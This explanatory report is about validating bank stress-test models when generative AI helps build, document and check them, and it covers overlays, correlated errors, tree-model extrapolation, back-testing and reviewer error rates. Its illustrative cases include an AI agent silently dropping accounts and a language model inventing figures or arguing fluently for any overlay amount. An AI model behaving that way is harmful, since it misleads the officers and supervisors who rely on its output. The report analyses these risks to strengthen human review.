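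Sub-certifications also leave gaps between departments. Suppose an AI agent takes the card file from the lending department, drops the accounts without credit scores and passes the rest to the modelling team. The head of card lending truthfully signs that the file was complete when it left, and the head of modelling truthfully signs that the approved model ran correctly on the data it received, but nobody signs for the removal of the accounts. When a bank gives an agent work that crosses departments, it needs to name someone responsible for each handover.

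### Overlays

An overlay starts when someone thinks a model is wrong in a particular way. The invented bank has $8bn of office loans, and its model projects a 5% loss on them, or $400m. The head of property lending thinks remote working will push losses higher. Comparable episodes suggest a loss nearer 7.5%, or $600m, so the manager proposes the $200m overlay.

The manager's memo should explain the weakness, the evidence, the calculation and when the overlay will end. An independent reviewer then challenges it, asking, for example, whether the 7.5% comes from office loans or from property lending in general, and whether the modelling team has already corrected for remote working, so that the overlay counts the same loss twice. A committee decides, and the bank records the amount, the reasons and who approved it. The Federal Reserve's 2015 letters likewise call for documentation and review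 of overlays, with more scrutiny for larger ones.

Aiken and colleagues describe a materiality threshold that the Federal Reserve proposed for changes to its own models. A change would be material if it could move any firm's projected CET1 ratio by 0.2 percentage points or more, or the average across firms by 0.1 or more. The threshold doesn't apply to banks' overlays, but a bank could use it for them. At a bank with $100bn of risk-weighted assets, the $200m overlay lowers the ratio by 0.2 points, so it would just count as material.

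Managers can stay under a fixed threshold. Five overlays of $150m would each fall below it but together move the ratio by 0.75 points. Overlays can also offset one another. If the committee adds $200m for offices and takes $150m off card losses, the net change is only $50m, though the bank has adjusted its models' results by $350m in total. The officer should see the additions and reductions separately and look especially closely at the reductions, since they make the bank look stronger.

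Managers used to write weak memos for weak overlays because they struggled to find reasons, and the committee may have relied on this clue without knowing it. The clue disappears when a language model drafts the justification, because the model can write an equally fluent case for $120m, $200m or $320m. The committee can test this by having the tool argue for a different amount from the same evidence. If the new memo is just as convincing, the first one persuaded through its writing, and the evidence does not settle the amount.

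The finished memo can also look the same whether the manager chose the $200m figure and the tool wrote it up, or the tool suggested it and the manager agreed. Even when the manager chose the figure, the memo may not give their real reasons. To show where the figure and reasons came from, the bank can record the manager's amount and reasons in a few lines before anyone opens the tool, then keep the tool's first draft with the final one. Someone also has to trace each figure in the memo to a source, which may take longer than writing the memo used to.

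### When one system builds and checks

The chain works because a second person might notice what the first one missed. But suppose a developer uses an AI system to write the card-loss model and its documentation, and the validator uses the same system to draft the validation report. The code drops accounts without credit scores. The documentation accurately describes the model as covering "all accounts with valid scores", and the validation report accurately confirms that the code matches the documentation. An officer who reads all three would find that they agree, even though the model leaves out $40m of losses.

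Comparing a model's code with its documentation is a standard validation test. It is useful when a person wrote each from their own understanding, because a misunderstanding tends to show up as a mismatch. When one system writes both, the two are likely to agree whether or not they are correct.

As an invented example, suppose the building system makes a serious mistake in 5% of its models, and an independent checker misses one mistake in five. Then 5% × 0.2 = 1% of models get through with a serious mistake. If the checker instead shares the builder's blind spots for half of the mistakes, and so misses all of those as well as one in five of the rest, the share rises to 5% × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 3%. Three times as many bad models get through, even though the bank has the same number of reports and signatures.

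Buying the checking tool from another supplier helps, but perhaps less than a bank would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even across different companies. The questions were multiple choice, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to loss models, but the finding is evidence against treating models from two suppliers as independent checks.

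People have this problem too. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to the same specification. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Human validation was never perfectly independent either, because validators who trained at the same universities and read the same textbooks as a bank's developers share some of their blind spots.

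AI can also strengthen validation. Validators have often lacked the time to rebuild a model from scratch, and a coding assistant may let them do it in days. The rebuild's independence depends on what they give the assistant. If they give it the developer's document, the rebuilt model will probably repeat the developer's assumptions.

### What it costs to keep the checks separate

The easiest remedy, which needs no new software, is for the validator to write down the tests and expected results before reading anything the developer or the developer's tool produced. For the card model, it would be enough to write that every account in the ledger should appear in the model's input or on a list of exclusions that a person has approved. That test catches the missing accounts whichever system wrote the code. This approach takes skilled staff time and duplicates some work when the developer has already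 run the same test.

Separate tools for building and checking cost more, because the bank pays for a second licence and a second security review, and its staff have to learn both systems. The money is unlikely to be the obstacle. If an independent rebuild of the card model took 300 hours, it would cost about $22,000 at the Federal Reserve's implied rate of about $72 an hour. But it would also take one person seven and a half weeks, which is longer than the bank can count on between the final scenarios and the filing date. In practice the rebuild has to happen before February, so any later change to the model gets a less thorough check.

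The Federal Reserve may have made one independent comparison easier. In 2025 it proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of its own stress-test models, along with their limitations and the alternatives it considered. A validator could use that material to build a benchmark independently of the bank's developers. The benchmark would lose that independence if the developers' tool had drawn on the same published models, and the staff memo lists a "model monoculture" as a possible drawback of publication.

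Retained prompts and version records help show who decided what. A log might show that the developer typed "deal with the missing scores" and that the agent chose to drop the accounts. Without the log, the choice looks like the developer's. Storage costs little, but the logs may contain customer data that the bank has to protect, and they could become evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation. They also become less useful once a supplier retires a model, because the bank can still read the prompts and responses but can't rerun the prompts on that model.

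For a reproducible run, the bank freezes the data, code and settings, and someone outside the original team reruns everything and gets the same ratio. The bank saves any number that came from a language model and reuses it in the rerun, because the model might give a different one next time. The rerun confirms that the reported 11% came from this code and these data, but 11% could still be wrong, since the missing $40m would also be missing from the rerun. The main drawback is the time the freeze takes. If the bank stops making changes on 25 March so that it can rerun the test by 5 April, it loses more than a week of its short window. If someone then finds a fault on 30 March, the bank needs either another full run or an exception that the officer must know about.

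### The 10,000 pages

Firms have also sent much of the chain's paperwork to the Federal Reserve to support their FR Y-14A projections. The 2025 proposal would drop the requirement to send it, and the staff estimated that this would cut each affected firm's submissions by more than 10,000 pages on average.

The Federal Reserve Board's May 2026 notice did not adopt the change. It completed the 2024 consultation and does not mention supporting documents. Where it refers to the November 2025 proposal, on matters such as credit-card loss sharing and hedges, it treats that proposal as a later exercise that was still open.

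*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board approved its September 2026 stress-test reforms by six votes to one. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), a Chinese news report on the vote, says the final rules largely matched the 2025 proposals. It is therefore fairly likely that the documentation requirement has been dropped or soon will be, but the Chinese report doesn't mention the requirement, and the Board could have handled changes to the forms separately. A bank should check the final rule and the FR Y-14A instructions for its next filing before it stops sending any documentation.

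The staff argue that the forms have matured and supervisors no longer need much of this material to assess a submission. Supervisors could still make targeted requests for similar information when they review a firm's capital plan. The time needed to read the material also supports the change. At three minutes a page, one examiner would need 500 hours to read 10,000 pages, or about twelve weeks of full-time work for a single bank, and the Federal Reserve publishes its own results in June, less than three months after the April filing. Generative AI strengthens the argument because examiners cannot judge the care behind a file by its size when a bank can produce another thousand tidy pages in an afternoon.

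The saving for banks may be smaller than the page count suggests. The Board estimates that the whole FR Y-14A takes 1,373 hours a year, which comes to about eight minutes a page even if filling in the form took no time. Either the estimate is too low or, more likely, most of the pages are internal documents that the bank would write anyway. The stress-test regulation still requires documentation, so a bank that stopped sending these pages would have to keep producing many of them.

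The case against the change is that if nobody outside the bank routinely receives the documents, their main readers will be the bank's own validators and auditors, whose independence AI may have weakened. Targeted requests also depend on the supervisor knowing what to ask for. An examiner who has seen only the total for office losses, and not that a language model suggested the $200m overlay, has little reason to ask for the prompts. A supervisor with every bank's documents could also notice that six banks use the same supplier's tool, which no single bank's audit department can see.

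The change could also narrow what the CFO attests to. Leaving an AI model off the inventory violates the reporting instructions only while they require an inventory. If that requirement is removed, the omission would no longer affect the attestation, although it could still violate the stress-test regulation.

鲍 reports that Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the September package, warned that it would significantly weaken the stress test. Another critic, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use stress tests to find vulnerabilities and challenge banks' assumptions. Neither is quoted on the documents, but supervisors would find Appel's approach hard to carry out without a regular account of those assumptions.

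The staff are probably right about the 10,000 pages, but their case for collecting nothing is less convincing. Twenty pages could cover the model inventory, a map from each model to the lines it feeds, the overlays above a set size, the open validation findings, and a list of the steps where generative AI chose a number or changed a record. An examiner could read that in an hour and know where to ask for more. The CFO needs much the same twenty pages before signing, so a sensible bank would write them whether or not the Federal Reserve collects them.

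## What can a reviewer test before signing?

Before the filing date, a reviewer can check that rerunning the calculation gives the same result and that projected losses grow as the recession gets worse, and can measure how far the bank's projection is from another model's. Because there is no actual loss to compare the projection with, it is most useful to look for signs that the model stops working somewhere between the mild recessions in its data and the severe one in the stress test. A boosted-tree model can fail in that range and still pass many of the usual checks.

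### A tree model at the edge of its data

Suppose the invented bank uses boosted trees for all its loan losses, and unemployment never rose above 8% in their training data but peaks at 10% in the scenario. A US bank can easily end up with such data, for example if its usable records start in mid-2013 and it leaves out the pandemic as unrepresentative.

This example uses unemployment as its only measure of the economy to keep the arithmetic simple. Scaled to the bank's current loan book, past losses were $1bn when unemployment peaked at 5%, $2bn at 6%, $3bn at 7% and $4bn at 8%.

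A regression tree sorts past observations into groups and predicts the average of each group. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) gives the formula as

f(x) = Σₘ cₘ × 1(x ∈ Rₘ)

Here Rₘ is a region of the input values, cₘ is the average past outcome in that region, and 1(…) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. Boosting adds many such trees together. With enough of them, the bank's model comes close to

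tree losses = 1 + 1(u > 5.5) + 1(u > 6.5) + 1(u > 7.5)

in billions of dollars, where u is peak unemployment in per cent. The computer picks thresholds that separate past observations from one another, so it can't place one above 8%, where it has no observations to separate. At 8% all three statements are true and the model gives $4bn. At 10% the same three statements are true, so the model gives $4bn again. It would give $4bn at 25%.

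A straight-line regression on the same four observations gives losses of $(u − 4)bn, which is $6bn when u is 10%. The table holds the bank's earnings at $3bn.

| Peak unemployment | Losses, tree model | Losses, regression | Final CET1 ratio, tree model | Final CET1 ratio, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2bn | $2bn | 13% | 13% |
| 8% | $4bn | $4bn | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | $4bn | $6bn | 11% | 9% |
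| 12% | $4bn | $8bn | 11% | 7% |
| 14% | $4bn | $10bn | 11% | 5% |

Both models fit the four past observations perfectly, so no measure of fit to those data can tell them apart.

A real model has many inputs, each with its own last threshold. If unemployment goes past its threshold, the projection stops responding to further moves in unemployment, but it can still respond to house prices that are within their past range. Forecasters know this limitation well. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021) calls it important for series such as hours worked, which left their usual range in the pandemic, and notes that neural networks don't share it.

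Developers can also change the trees. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) discusses a version that fits a straight line in each group instead of using an average, and *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020) describes a forest that can project beyond its data. Either change would make the bank's forecast losses keep rising after unemployment passes 8%. But the rate of increase would come from milder recessions, so the bank would still be assuming that the next two points of unemployment do about as much damage as the last two.

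### Running it again

The simplest test is the frozen rerun described earlier. If it gives 10.9% instead of 11%, the bank can usually find the cause, such as a changed file or a manual step that nobody wrote down. The reviewer should also work out the last few lines by hand, because a wrong sign in a spreadsheet can do as much harm as a bad model.

The reviewer can also retrain a machine-learning model many times from different random starting points to see how much its answer depends on chance. In the earlier card example, this would have shown that equally accurate versions of the model predicted default rates from 10% to 12%.

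Agreement between retrained models can also be falsely reassuring. Fifty retrained versions of the tree model would all stop responding at about 8% unemployment because they have the same data, so they would agree closely on a figure near $4bn.

### Making the recession worse

A reviewer can find the flat stretch in an afternoon by running the model at unemployment rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and so on up to 14%, and plotting the losses. Losses should rise at every step. Some machine-learning software lets a developer require that predicted losses never fall as unemployment rises, and a bank may offer this setting as evidence that the model behaves sensibly. A flat line also meets that requirement, so the reviewer still has to check how much losses rise at each step.

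*Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios* (2026), which is about market risk, lists three requirements for a stress-test model. It must not collapse under extreme shocks, it must overestimate losses rather than underestimate them, and the bank must be able to trace its result to particular inputs. The tree model does very well on stability because its output stays constant under extreme shocks, but it does badly on caution. The requirement to overestimate is debatable. A bank that builds caution into every model loses track of its best estimate, and it may be clearer to add the caution at the end as an overlay.

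Next, the reviewer changes the inputs one at a time. With house prices back in the example, the model might give these losses for a recession within the range of its data.

| | House prices steady | House prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment 5% | $1bn | $1.5bn |
| Unemployment 8% | $2.5bn | $4bn |

Higher unemployment alone adds $1.5bn to projected losses, and lower house prices alone add $0.5bn. Together they add $3bn, which is $1bn more than the sum of the two. The extra $1bn comes from borrowers who lose their jobs and can't repay the mortgage by selling the house. Changing one input at a time misses this loss, so a reviewer should also change inputs in pairs. Ten economic inputs make 45 pairs, which a computer can run overnight.

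Stress tests of trading portfolios have a similar problem. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) describes the standard method as moving a few market factors and holding the others still, but a fall in share prices also moves the other factors. In the paper's experiments with options on the S&P 500, the standard method could substantially understate risk, even for portfolios that looked safe.

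### The $2bn gap

The regression is a challenger model, a second model the bank builds separately to compare with the main one. The reviewer has a final ratio of 11% from one model and 9% from the other.

The reviewer can start by running both models at 8% unemployment. In this example they agree there, so the whole gap comes from going beyond the data. The reviewer can then say that the $4bn is an estimate for an 8% recession and that the bank has no tree-based estimate for a 10% one. If the models had already been $2bn apart at 8%, the trees' flat stretch would not explain that part of the gap, and the reviewer would have to look for another cause, perhaps in the data.

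The reviewer can't conclude that $6bn is right. That figure is also a guess, and the regression's straight line is unreliable at low unemployment too, since it gives no losses at 4%. If losses speed up as unemployment rises, the true figure could be $8bn. The midpoint of $5bn is no better founded, because it averages a figure for the wrong recession with a guess about the right one.

The final ratios also make the gap look less serious than it is. If all the losses come in the first four quarters, by which time the bank has earned only $1.33bn, the low point is about 9.3% with the tree model and 7.3% with the regression. Both are well above the 4.5% minimum, but 7.3% is below the 8% the bank needed in the earlier example to avoid limits on its dividends.

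Even careful forecasts normally differ. In December 2018, the Federal Reserve's staff expected the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2019, while its main economic model gave 1.1%, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026). The staff reported both figures in the same document, and a bank could easily show its officer differing forecasts together in the same way.

Two forecasts may also differ because of their data rather than the type of model. In *Policy uncertainty, financial stability, and stress testing*, Kupiec applied one statistical method to the records of individual banks and to those of a representative bank, and the forecasts differed dramatically. A reviewer who changes the data and the method together can't tell which caused the difference, so it is better to change one, rerun the forecast, and then change the other.

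Agreement between the models can also mislead. A random forest trained on the same data would also give about $4bn, because it is made of trees too. A challenger is most useful when it would fail in a different way. In *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025), three models all projected a serious US contraction under the Federal Reserve's adverse scenario for 2024, though one of the tree-based models projected a somewhat milder downturn than the others. The reviewer would have to look for a cause other than the limits of the training data, because the models were trained on the years 1976 to 2023, when unemployment went above 10% more than once.

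The Federal Reserve's published models may offer another comparison if the reviewer uses the right version. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the 2026 test generally used the 2025 models, but the October 2025 documents also describe changes the Board had only proposed, so a validator who includes those changes will not reproduce the model behind the 2026 results.

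### Searching for the breach

The reverse stress test mentioned earlier works backward from failure, here a CET1 ratio below 4.5%. The largest loss the invented bank can bear is

capital + earnings − minimum ratio × risk-weighted assets = 12 + 3 − 0.045 × 100 = $10.5bn

by the end of the ninth quarter, or about $8.8bn if the losses all come in the first four. With the regression, it takes unemployment of 14.5% to cause the larger loss and 12.8% to cause the smaller one. With the tree model, no rate of unemployment does it. A bank that cannot fail in its own model has found a fault in the model, and this search would expose it even if nobody had thought to look at the trees.

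*Assessing the Basel II Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2014) applies a formula of this form to Australia's major banks. It estimates that about 99.9% of economic scenarios would have left the banks, taken together, above a 4% floor in 2012. This may overstate their safety, because the calculation covers only credit losses and leaves out how different risks can worsen each other.

When a model has many inputs, a huge number of combinations would breach the capital minimum, and most of them are implausible. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) therefore searches for the most probable combination that breaches it, then collects others that are nearly as probable but involve different events. The second step may be more useful to a reviewer, because it could show that a payments failure is nearly as likely to make the bank fail as a property crash.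 *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) similarly works backward from a loss to find market shocks that fit both the loss and the past relationships between the risk factors. Both searches rely on the bank's models. If the loss model is too optimistic, the search returns a recession more severe than the one that would actually make the bank fail, and reviewers are falsely reassured.

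Supervisors use the method too. Australia's central bank ran its stress-test model in reverse during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Macrofinancial Stress Testing on Australian Banks* (2022). In 2026 the ECB asked 110 euro-area banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower their CET1 ratios by three percentage points, and it found that most translated their scenarios into risk drivers in a meaningful way. A fall of that size would take the invented bank's ratio from 12% to 9%. The bank's regression forecasts a 9% ratio at 10% unemployment, but its tree model never forecasts a ratio that low.

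### Why past recessions prove little

Back-testing compares a model's earlier forecasts with what later happened. It is one form of outcomes analysis, a term the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies use in their 2026 guidance. They note that the approach depends partly on what data are available. There are hardly any data for a severe recession.

Suppose a sound model gives a range of losses that contains the true figure in nine recessions out of ten, and a poor model's range contains it in only five out of ten. The reviewer passes a model if its range was right every time. If the recessions are independent, the chance of passing is pⁿ, where p is the chance of being right in one recession and n is the number of recessions. With two recessions,

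sound model: 0.9² = 81%; poor model: 0.5² = 25%.

A quarter of poor models pass and almost a fifth of sound ones fail. If the reviewer initially thought the model was equally likely to be sound or poor, a pass raises the chance that it is sound to 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.25), or 76%. That is some evidence, but not much to base a capital plan on. After five recessions, only 3% of poor models would still pass, but only 59% of sound ones would. Few banks have detailed loan records for five recessions, even if they have many accounts.

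A poor model's chance of passing may be higher than 25%. If the bank used one of the two recessions to build the model, only the other is a fair test, and half of all poor models pass it. Banks also try several models before they choose one. *Predicting Default Probabilities for Stress Tests* (2022) compared 43 models, using software that anyone can download. If a bank tries ten poor models with unrelated errors, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) that at least one passes on both recessions. In practice the errors would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a reviewer should still ask how many models the developers tried.

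A fair back-test also has to withhold data from after the forecast date. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026), a study of market stress, re-estimates each of its models every month using only information available by then. A bank that trains a model on data up to 2025 and then tests it on 2009 is only checking how well the model reproduces its training data.

A reviewer can't rely on a good fit to the training data. Kupiec (2018), in *On the accuracy of alternative approaches for calibrating bank stress test models*, tested several models using the 2008 financial crisis as the stress scenario. Their accuracy differed greatly, but the differences did not show in the statistics from the data used to build them. A simple one-equation model was by far the most accurate. *Forecasting Credit Card Portfolio Losses in the Great Recession*, a Philadelphia Fed paper, is more encouraging. It found that credit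 card models built on a period with a serious downturn could project losses as high as those the lenders suffered. Both findings suggest that a reviewer should ask how bad the worst quarter in the training data was before asking how well the model fits.

A reviewer can partly get around the shortage of recessions by checking a stress test against the economic conditions that actually followed. In *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) examined the 2014 European test, in which banks had projected their losses under a baseline and an adverse scenario. They used the difference between the two projections to estimate how strongly each bank's projected losses responded to growth, inflation and unemployment. They then predicted losses from the actual economic figures and compared them with the losses that occurred. The predictions were unbiased on average,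 but they understated exposures in countries whose banking systems had been weak to begin with.

This is a clever use of a scenario that never happened, and a bank could do the same with its old filings. But the economy that followed was nothing like the adverse scenario, so the comparison mostly tests how the projections work in fairly ordinary years. The tree model would probably pass, because it works well up to 8%. Philippon and his co-authors also had only one observation of losses per bank, so for more data they checked whether bank shares reacted to 949 surprises in economic news as the estimated exposures implied, and found that they did.

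Trading losses are much easier to back-test. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) tested each model on 7,286 forecasts of stressed ten-day losses. A standard volatility model was the most accurate, while the method that banks use most did only slightly better than the worst. Cai and colleagues suggest back-testing every day. A bank can take the scenario that occurred that day, usually a mild one, run it as of the previous evening, and compare the result with the day's actual profit or loss. They say this is not standard practice.

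Real events occasionally come close to a severe scenario. The market shock in the Federal Reserve's 2020 test resembled what happened that March, and *The Fed's stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*, by two banking-industry advocates, uses the resemblance to criticise the Fed's models. The advocates have an interest in lower capital requirements, and their comparison rests on a single market shock. The same caution applies to a bank that cites March 2020 as proof that its own model works.

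### What Shapley values show

A reviewer can't tell why losses rose by reading a model with hundreds of decision trees. Feature-attribution methods instead divide the model's result among its inputs. The best-known ones use Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. An input's Shapley value is the change in the result when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

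In the house-price table, losses go from $1bn to $4bn. If unemployment changes first it adds $1.5bn, and if it changes after house prices it adds $2.5bn, so its Shapley value is

½ × (2.5 − 1) + ½ × (4 − 1.5) = $2bn.

The method attributes ½ × (1.5 − 1) + ½ × (4 − 2.5) = $1bn to house prices. It is appealing partly because the two values add up to the $3bn rise, including the extra $1bn that the one-at-a-time test missed.

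Attributions like these are good for finding models that rely on the wrong inputs or use them wrongly. A reviewer would have reason to question the developer if falling house prices appeared to reduce mortgage losses, or if most of a card projection came from the month in which customers opened their accounts.

The difficulty comes from inputs that move together, as most economic series do in a recession. To isolate the effect of unemployment, the software has to replace the actual house prices with other values. One method draws these at random from the data, which can mean running the model on 8% unemployment during a housing boom, a combination that was not in its training data and may never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) compares this to asking about a child under 16 with a driving licence.

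The other method fills in the house prices that usually go with 8% unemployment. This avoids the impossible combinations, but it divides credit among related inputs. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), two closely related inputs can get similar values even if the model uses only one of them. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) gives an extreme case for a version of the method that measures each input's overall importance. If d inputs move in perfect step and only one drives the outcome, with a coefficient of β, that input's value is β²/d, so with five such inputs it gets a fifth of the credit.

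*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends having both methods, because the random method describes how the model is built and the other can reveal hidden relationships in the data. That seems right, but a bank then has to state which one it used. A chart that attributes $1bn to house prices could mean the model relies on them, or only that they tend to fall when unemployment rises.

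*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further, using example functions to prove that even exact Shapley values can give weight to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. Exact values therefore don't guarantee that a bank's charts identify the relevant inputs, but the paper doesn't measure how often those charts are wrong.

The most serious problem with the tree model's chart is that it doesn't show that raising unemployment from 8% to 10% had no effect on the model's output. The output is the same at both levels whatever house prices do, so the random method gives the same Shapley values for both, $2bn for unemployment and $1bn for house prices. The chart looks reasonable, and even a reviewer who reads such charts well would miss the fault, so the plot of losses against unemployment has to come first.

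### Figures that came from a language model

These tests suit a model that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. The reviewer needs different tests if a language model drafted the written explanation or suggested the $200m overlay.

A reviewer should trace every figure in the text to a line in the bank's records or to a published source. Checking a sample isn't enough when only a few figures are invented. If a draft contains 200 figures and four are invented, a random check of 30 has only a 48% chance of finding even one. Software can look up all 200, but a person still has to check what each number refers to. For example, a draft might justify an overlay on office loans with a 2009 loss rate of 9.4% that is in the records but applies to credit cards.

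A reviewer can **repeat the run** by giving the tool the same prompt and documents several times and comparing the answers. Differences in wording hardly matter. A more useful measure, from *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of language models in financial work, counts a run as different if any number or cited source has changed, ignoring trivial differences such as commas in large numbers. The study fixed the random seed and recorded the exact version of the model and software for each run, and a bank should do the same.

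A few repeats can miss an occasional fault. If the tool changes a figure in 5% of runs, ten repeats will all agree about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). It takes about 60 repeats without a change to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%. A tool that gives the same wrong figure every time would also pass this test, so repeating the run can't replace tracing the figures.

A reviewer can change the prompt and check that the proposed overlay changes only when it should. If the reviewer rewords the request or reorders the documents, the overlay should stay at about $200m. If the reviewer replaces the evidence of a 7.5% loss on offices with evidence of a 5% loss, which is what the model already projects, there should no longer be a case for an overlay. If the tool still proposes $200m, it isn't using the evidence.

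The reviewer should also remove any suggested numbers from the prompt, since Soleimani's model largely copied the severity in its prompts. For the overlay, a reviewer could ask one copy of the tool whether office losses look too low and another whether they look too high. If both answers are yes, the bank has learned very little about office losses.

### A range instead of a single figure

Most of these tests end in a pass or a list of faults. The officer can learn more from a range of uncertainty, because it shows how wrong the forecast might be. The simplest way to make one is to collect the model's past errors, find the size that 90% of them stayed below, and add that amount to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the range. The range will contain the true figure about 90% of the time, as long as the future resembles the past.

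In a stress test it doesn't. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the next day's price swings for 11 funds and 50 large US shares from 2012 to 2025. Their basic method used the latest 250 errors. For the funds, its 90% ranges were right 90.0% of the time overall, but only 75.8% of the time on the 156 days when markets were very nervous. The overall figure hid this because those days were so rare:

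(156 × 0.758 + 3,364 × 0.907) ÷ 3,520 = 0.900

The method also had few relevant errors to draw on when volatility returned after a calm period. Under 10% of its stored errors then came from volatile markets, and in three of the 12 such cases none did. When Han and Lin kept all the older errors from volatile markets, the ranges contained the actual outcome 90.1% of the time on volatile days, but they were about 60% wider. The method had thousands of daily price outcomes to learn from. A bank projecting loan losses over nine quarters has far fewer outcomes, so its range for a severe recession is probably even less reliable unless the bank has deliberately widened it.

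The type of model affects the range too. In a Federal Reserve study of bank loan losses, ordinary linear models gave much too little weight to very large losses. A model that let bad losses persist for longer produced ranges that extended further toward large losses and usually contained those of the 2007–09 crisis. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* finds related faults in the ranges around the Federal Reserve staff's economic forecasts. The simulated ranges are nearly symmetrical, and neither they nor the ranges based on past errors widen until a shock has reached the data.

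The bank should also state the assumptions behind a range. Supervisors tell banks to treat the path of the economy in a stress test as known. *Generalized Impulse Responses of Portfolio Default Probabilities* (2026) finds that fixing the path at its average lowers the projected level of default risk but hardly changes the response to a shock. The default formula from the card model shows how the level can fall. A score of −2 gives a default rate of 11.9%. If the score is equally likely to be −2.5 or −1.5, the default rate is 7.6% or 18.2%, which averages 12.9%. For the FR Y-14A, the bank has to follow the given path, so its range covers only errors in the models and data. For the bank's own budget, the range should also cover uncertainty about the economy.

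Muller, Botha and Beyers (2026), in *An extendable, integrated, and dynamic approach to forecasting and stress-testing credit risk*, use simulation to produce a range of default and loss rates. They generate many loan portfolios, including new lending, vary the loans' characteristics to represent stress, and calculate these rates for each portfolio. This gives a bank a range even when it has data from few recessions. But the loans in their study are simulated, so the width of the range depends on the researchers' assumptions.

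Suppose the invented bank tells its officer only that the low point of the CET1 ratio is 9.3%. The officer learns little more than that the ratio stays above the 4.5% minimum. Suppose the bank also says that losses could plausibly be anywhere from $3.5bn to $8bn, which would put the low point between 5.3% and 9.8% if they all came in the first four quarters. The officer can then see that 9.3% is near the optimistic end, since the low point could be 4 points lower but only 0.5 points higher, and that the worst result in the range is just 0.8 points above the minimum. An officer at another bank that reports 9.3% with a range of 8.8% to 9.8% could sign with fewer questions, provided the bank estimated the range honestly.

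How much a loss range tells the officer depends on how the bank produced it. If the hypothetical bank retrained its tree model fifty times to get the range, it might report losses of $3.9bn to $4.1bn, and the officer would mistake the weakest projection in the filing for the most certain. An officer who sees a very narrow range for a severe scenario should ask whether it includes the challenger model's $6bn loss estimate.

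## How well do people catch errors in AI output?

People who review AI output miss many of its errors, and in one large experiment an AI assistant made reviewers worse at finding the serious ones. This matters for certification because even the best technical test depends on someone noticing the result and acting on it. No one seems to have published an experiment that planted errors in a bank's stress test and counted how many its reviewers found, so the evidence comes from other tasks, some much closer to a stress test than others.

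### Looking for errors in someone else's analysis

The closest task to certifying an AI-generated forecast is probably checking the data and code behind a published result. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) split 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a social-science article with its data and code. The organisers knew of coding errors in the articles that they had not made public, including badly merged datasets, wrongly defined variables and inconsistent rules about which records to keep.

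Each team had seven hours to reproduce the main results, look for errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. A third group, the AI-led teams, had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article or the code themselves.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
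| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People with ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without it, but they found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the article's claims. The difference in minor errors between the two groups could be due to chance. So a bank shouldn't take a successful rerun as a sign that its reviewers also looked hard for mistakes.

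A validator looking for dropped card accounts does much the same work as these teams. But the errors in the articles were made by people, so the experiment measures how AI affects the search for errors, not how well people catch errors made by AI. The teams were also new to the material and received co-authorship whether or not they found anything, while a bank's validators know their data and have more than a day. The events used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and current models are far stronger. Teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, but there were too few of them to be sure.

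### Correcting a number that is plainly wrong

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a much easier task. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise scored 5 out of 10, with a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong. From the list, the teachers could work out the fair score, which was 8 for some and 2 for others. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI had.

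When the fair score was 8, teachers' final scores were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had marked the work and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the error by about 0.30 points, or 22%. When the fair score was 2, the label made no significant difference.

The 1.39 may be the more worrying number, because the original score was three points off and the right answer was on the page, yet the average teacher left a sizeable error even without the AI label. Reviewers of projected losses have no answer key to check against. School marks are weak evidence, though, that reviewers would also accept an AI's unusually high loss projection because it looks strict.

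The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A bank can accidentally create the same problem by letting managers accept a proposed overlay with one click but requiring a memo and a committee meeting to reject it. Busy managers will then let some bad overlays through.

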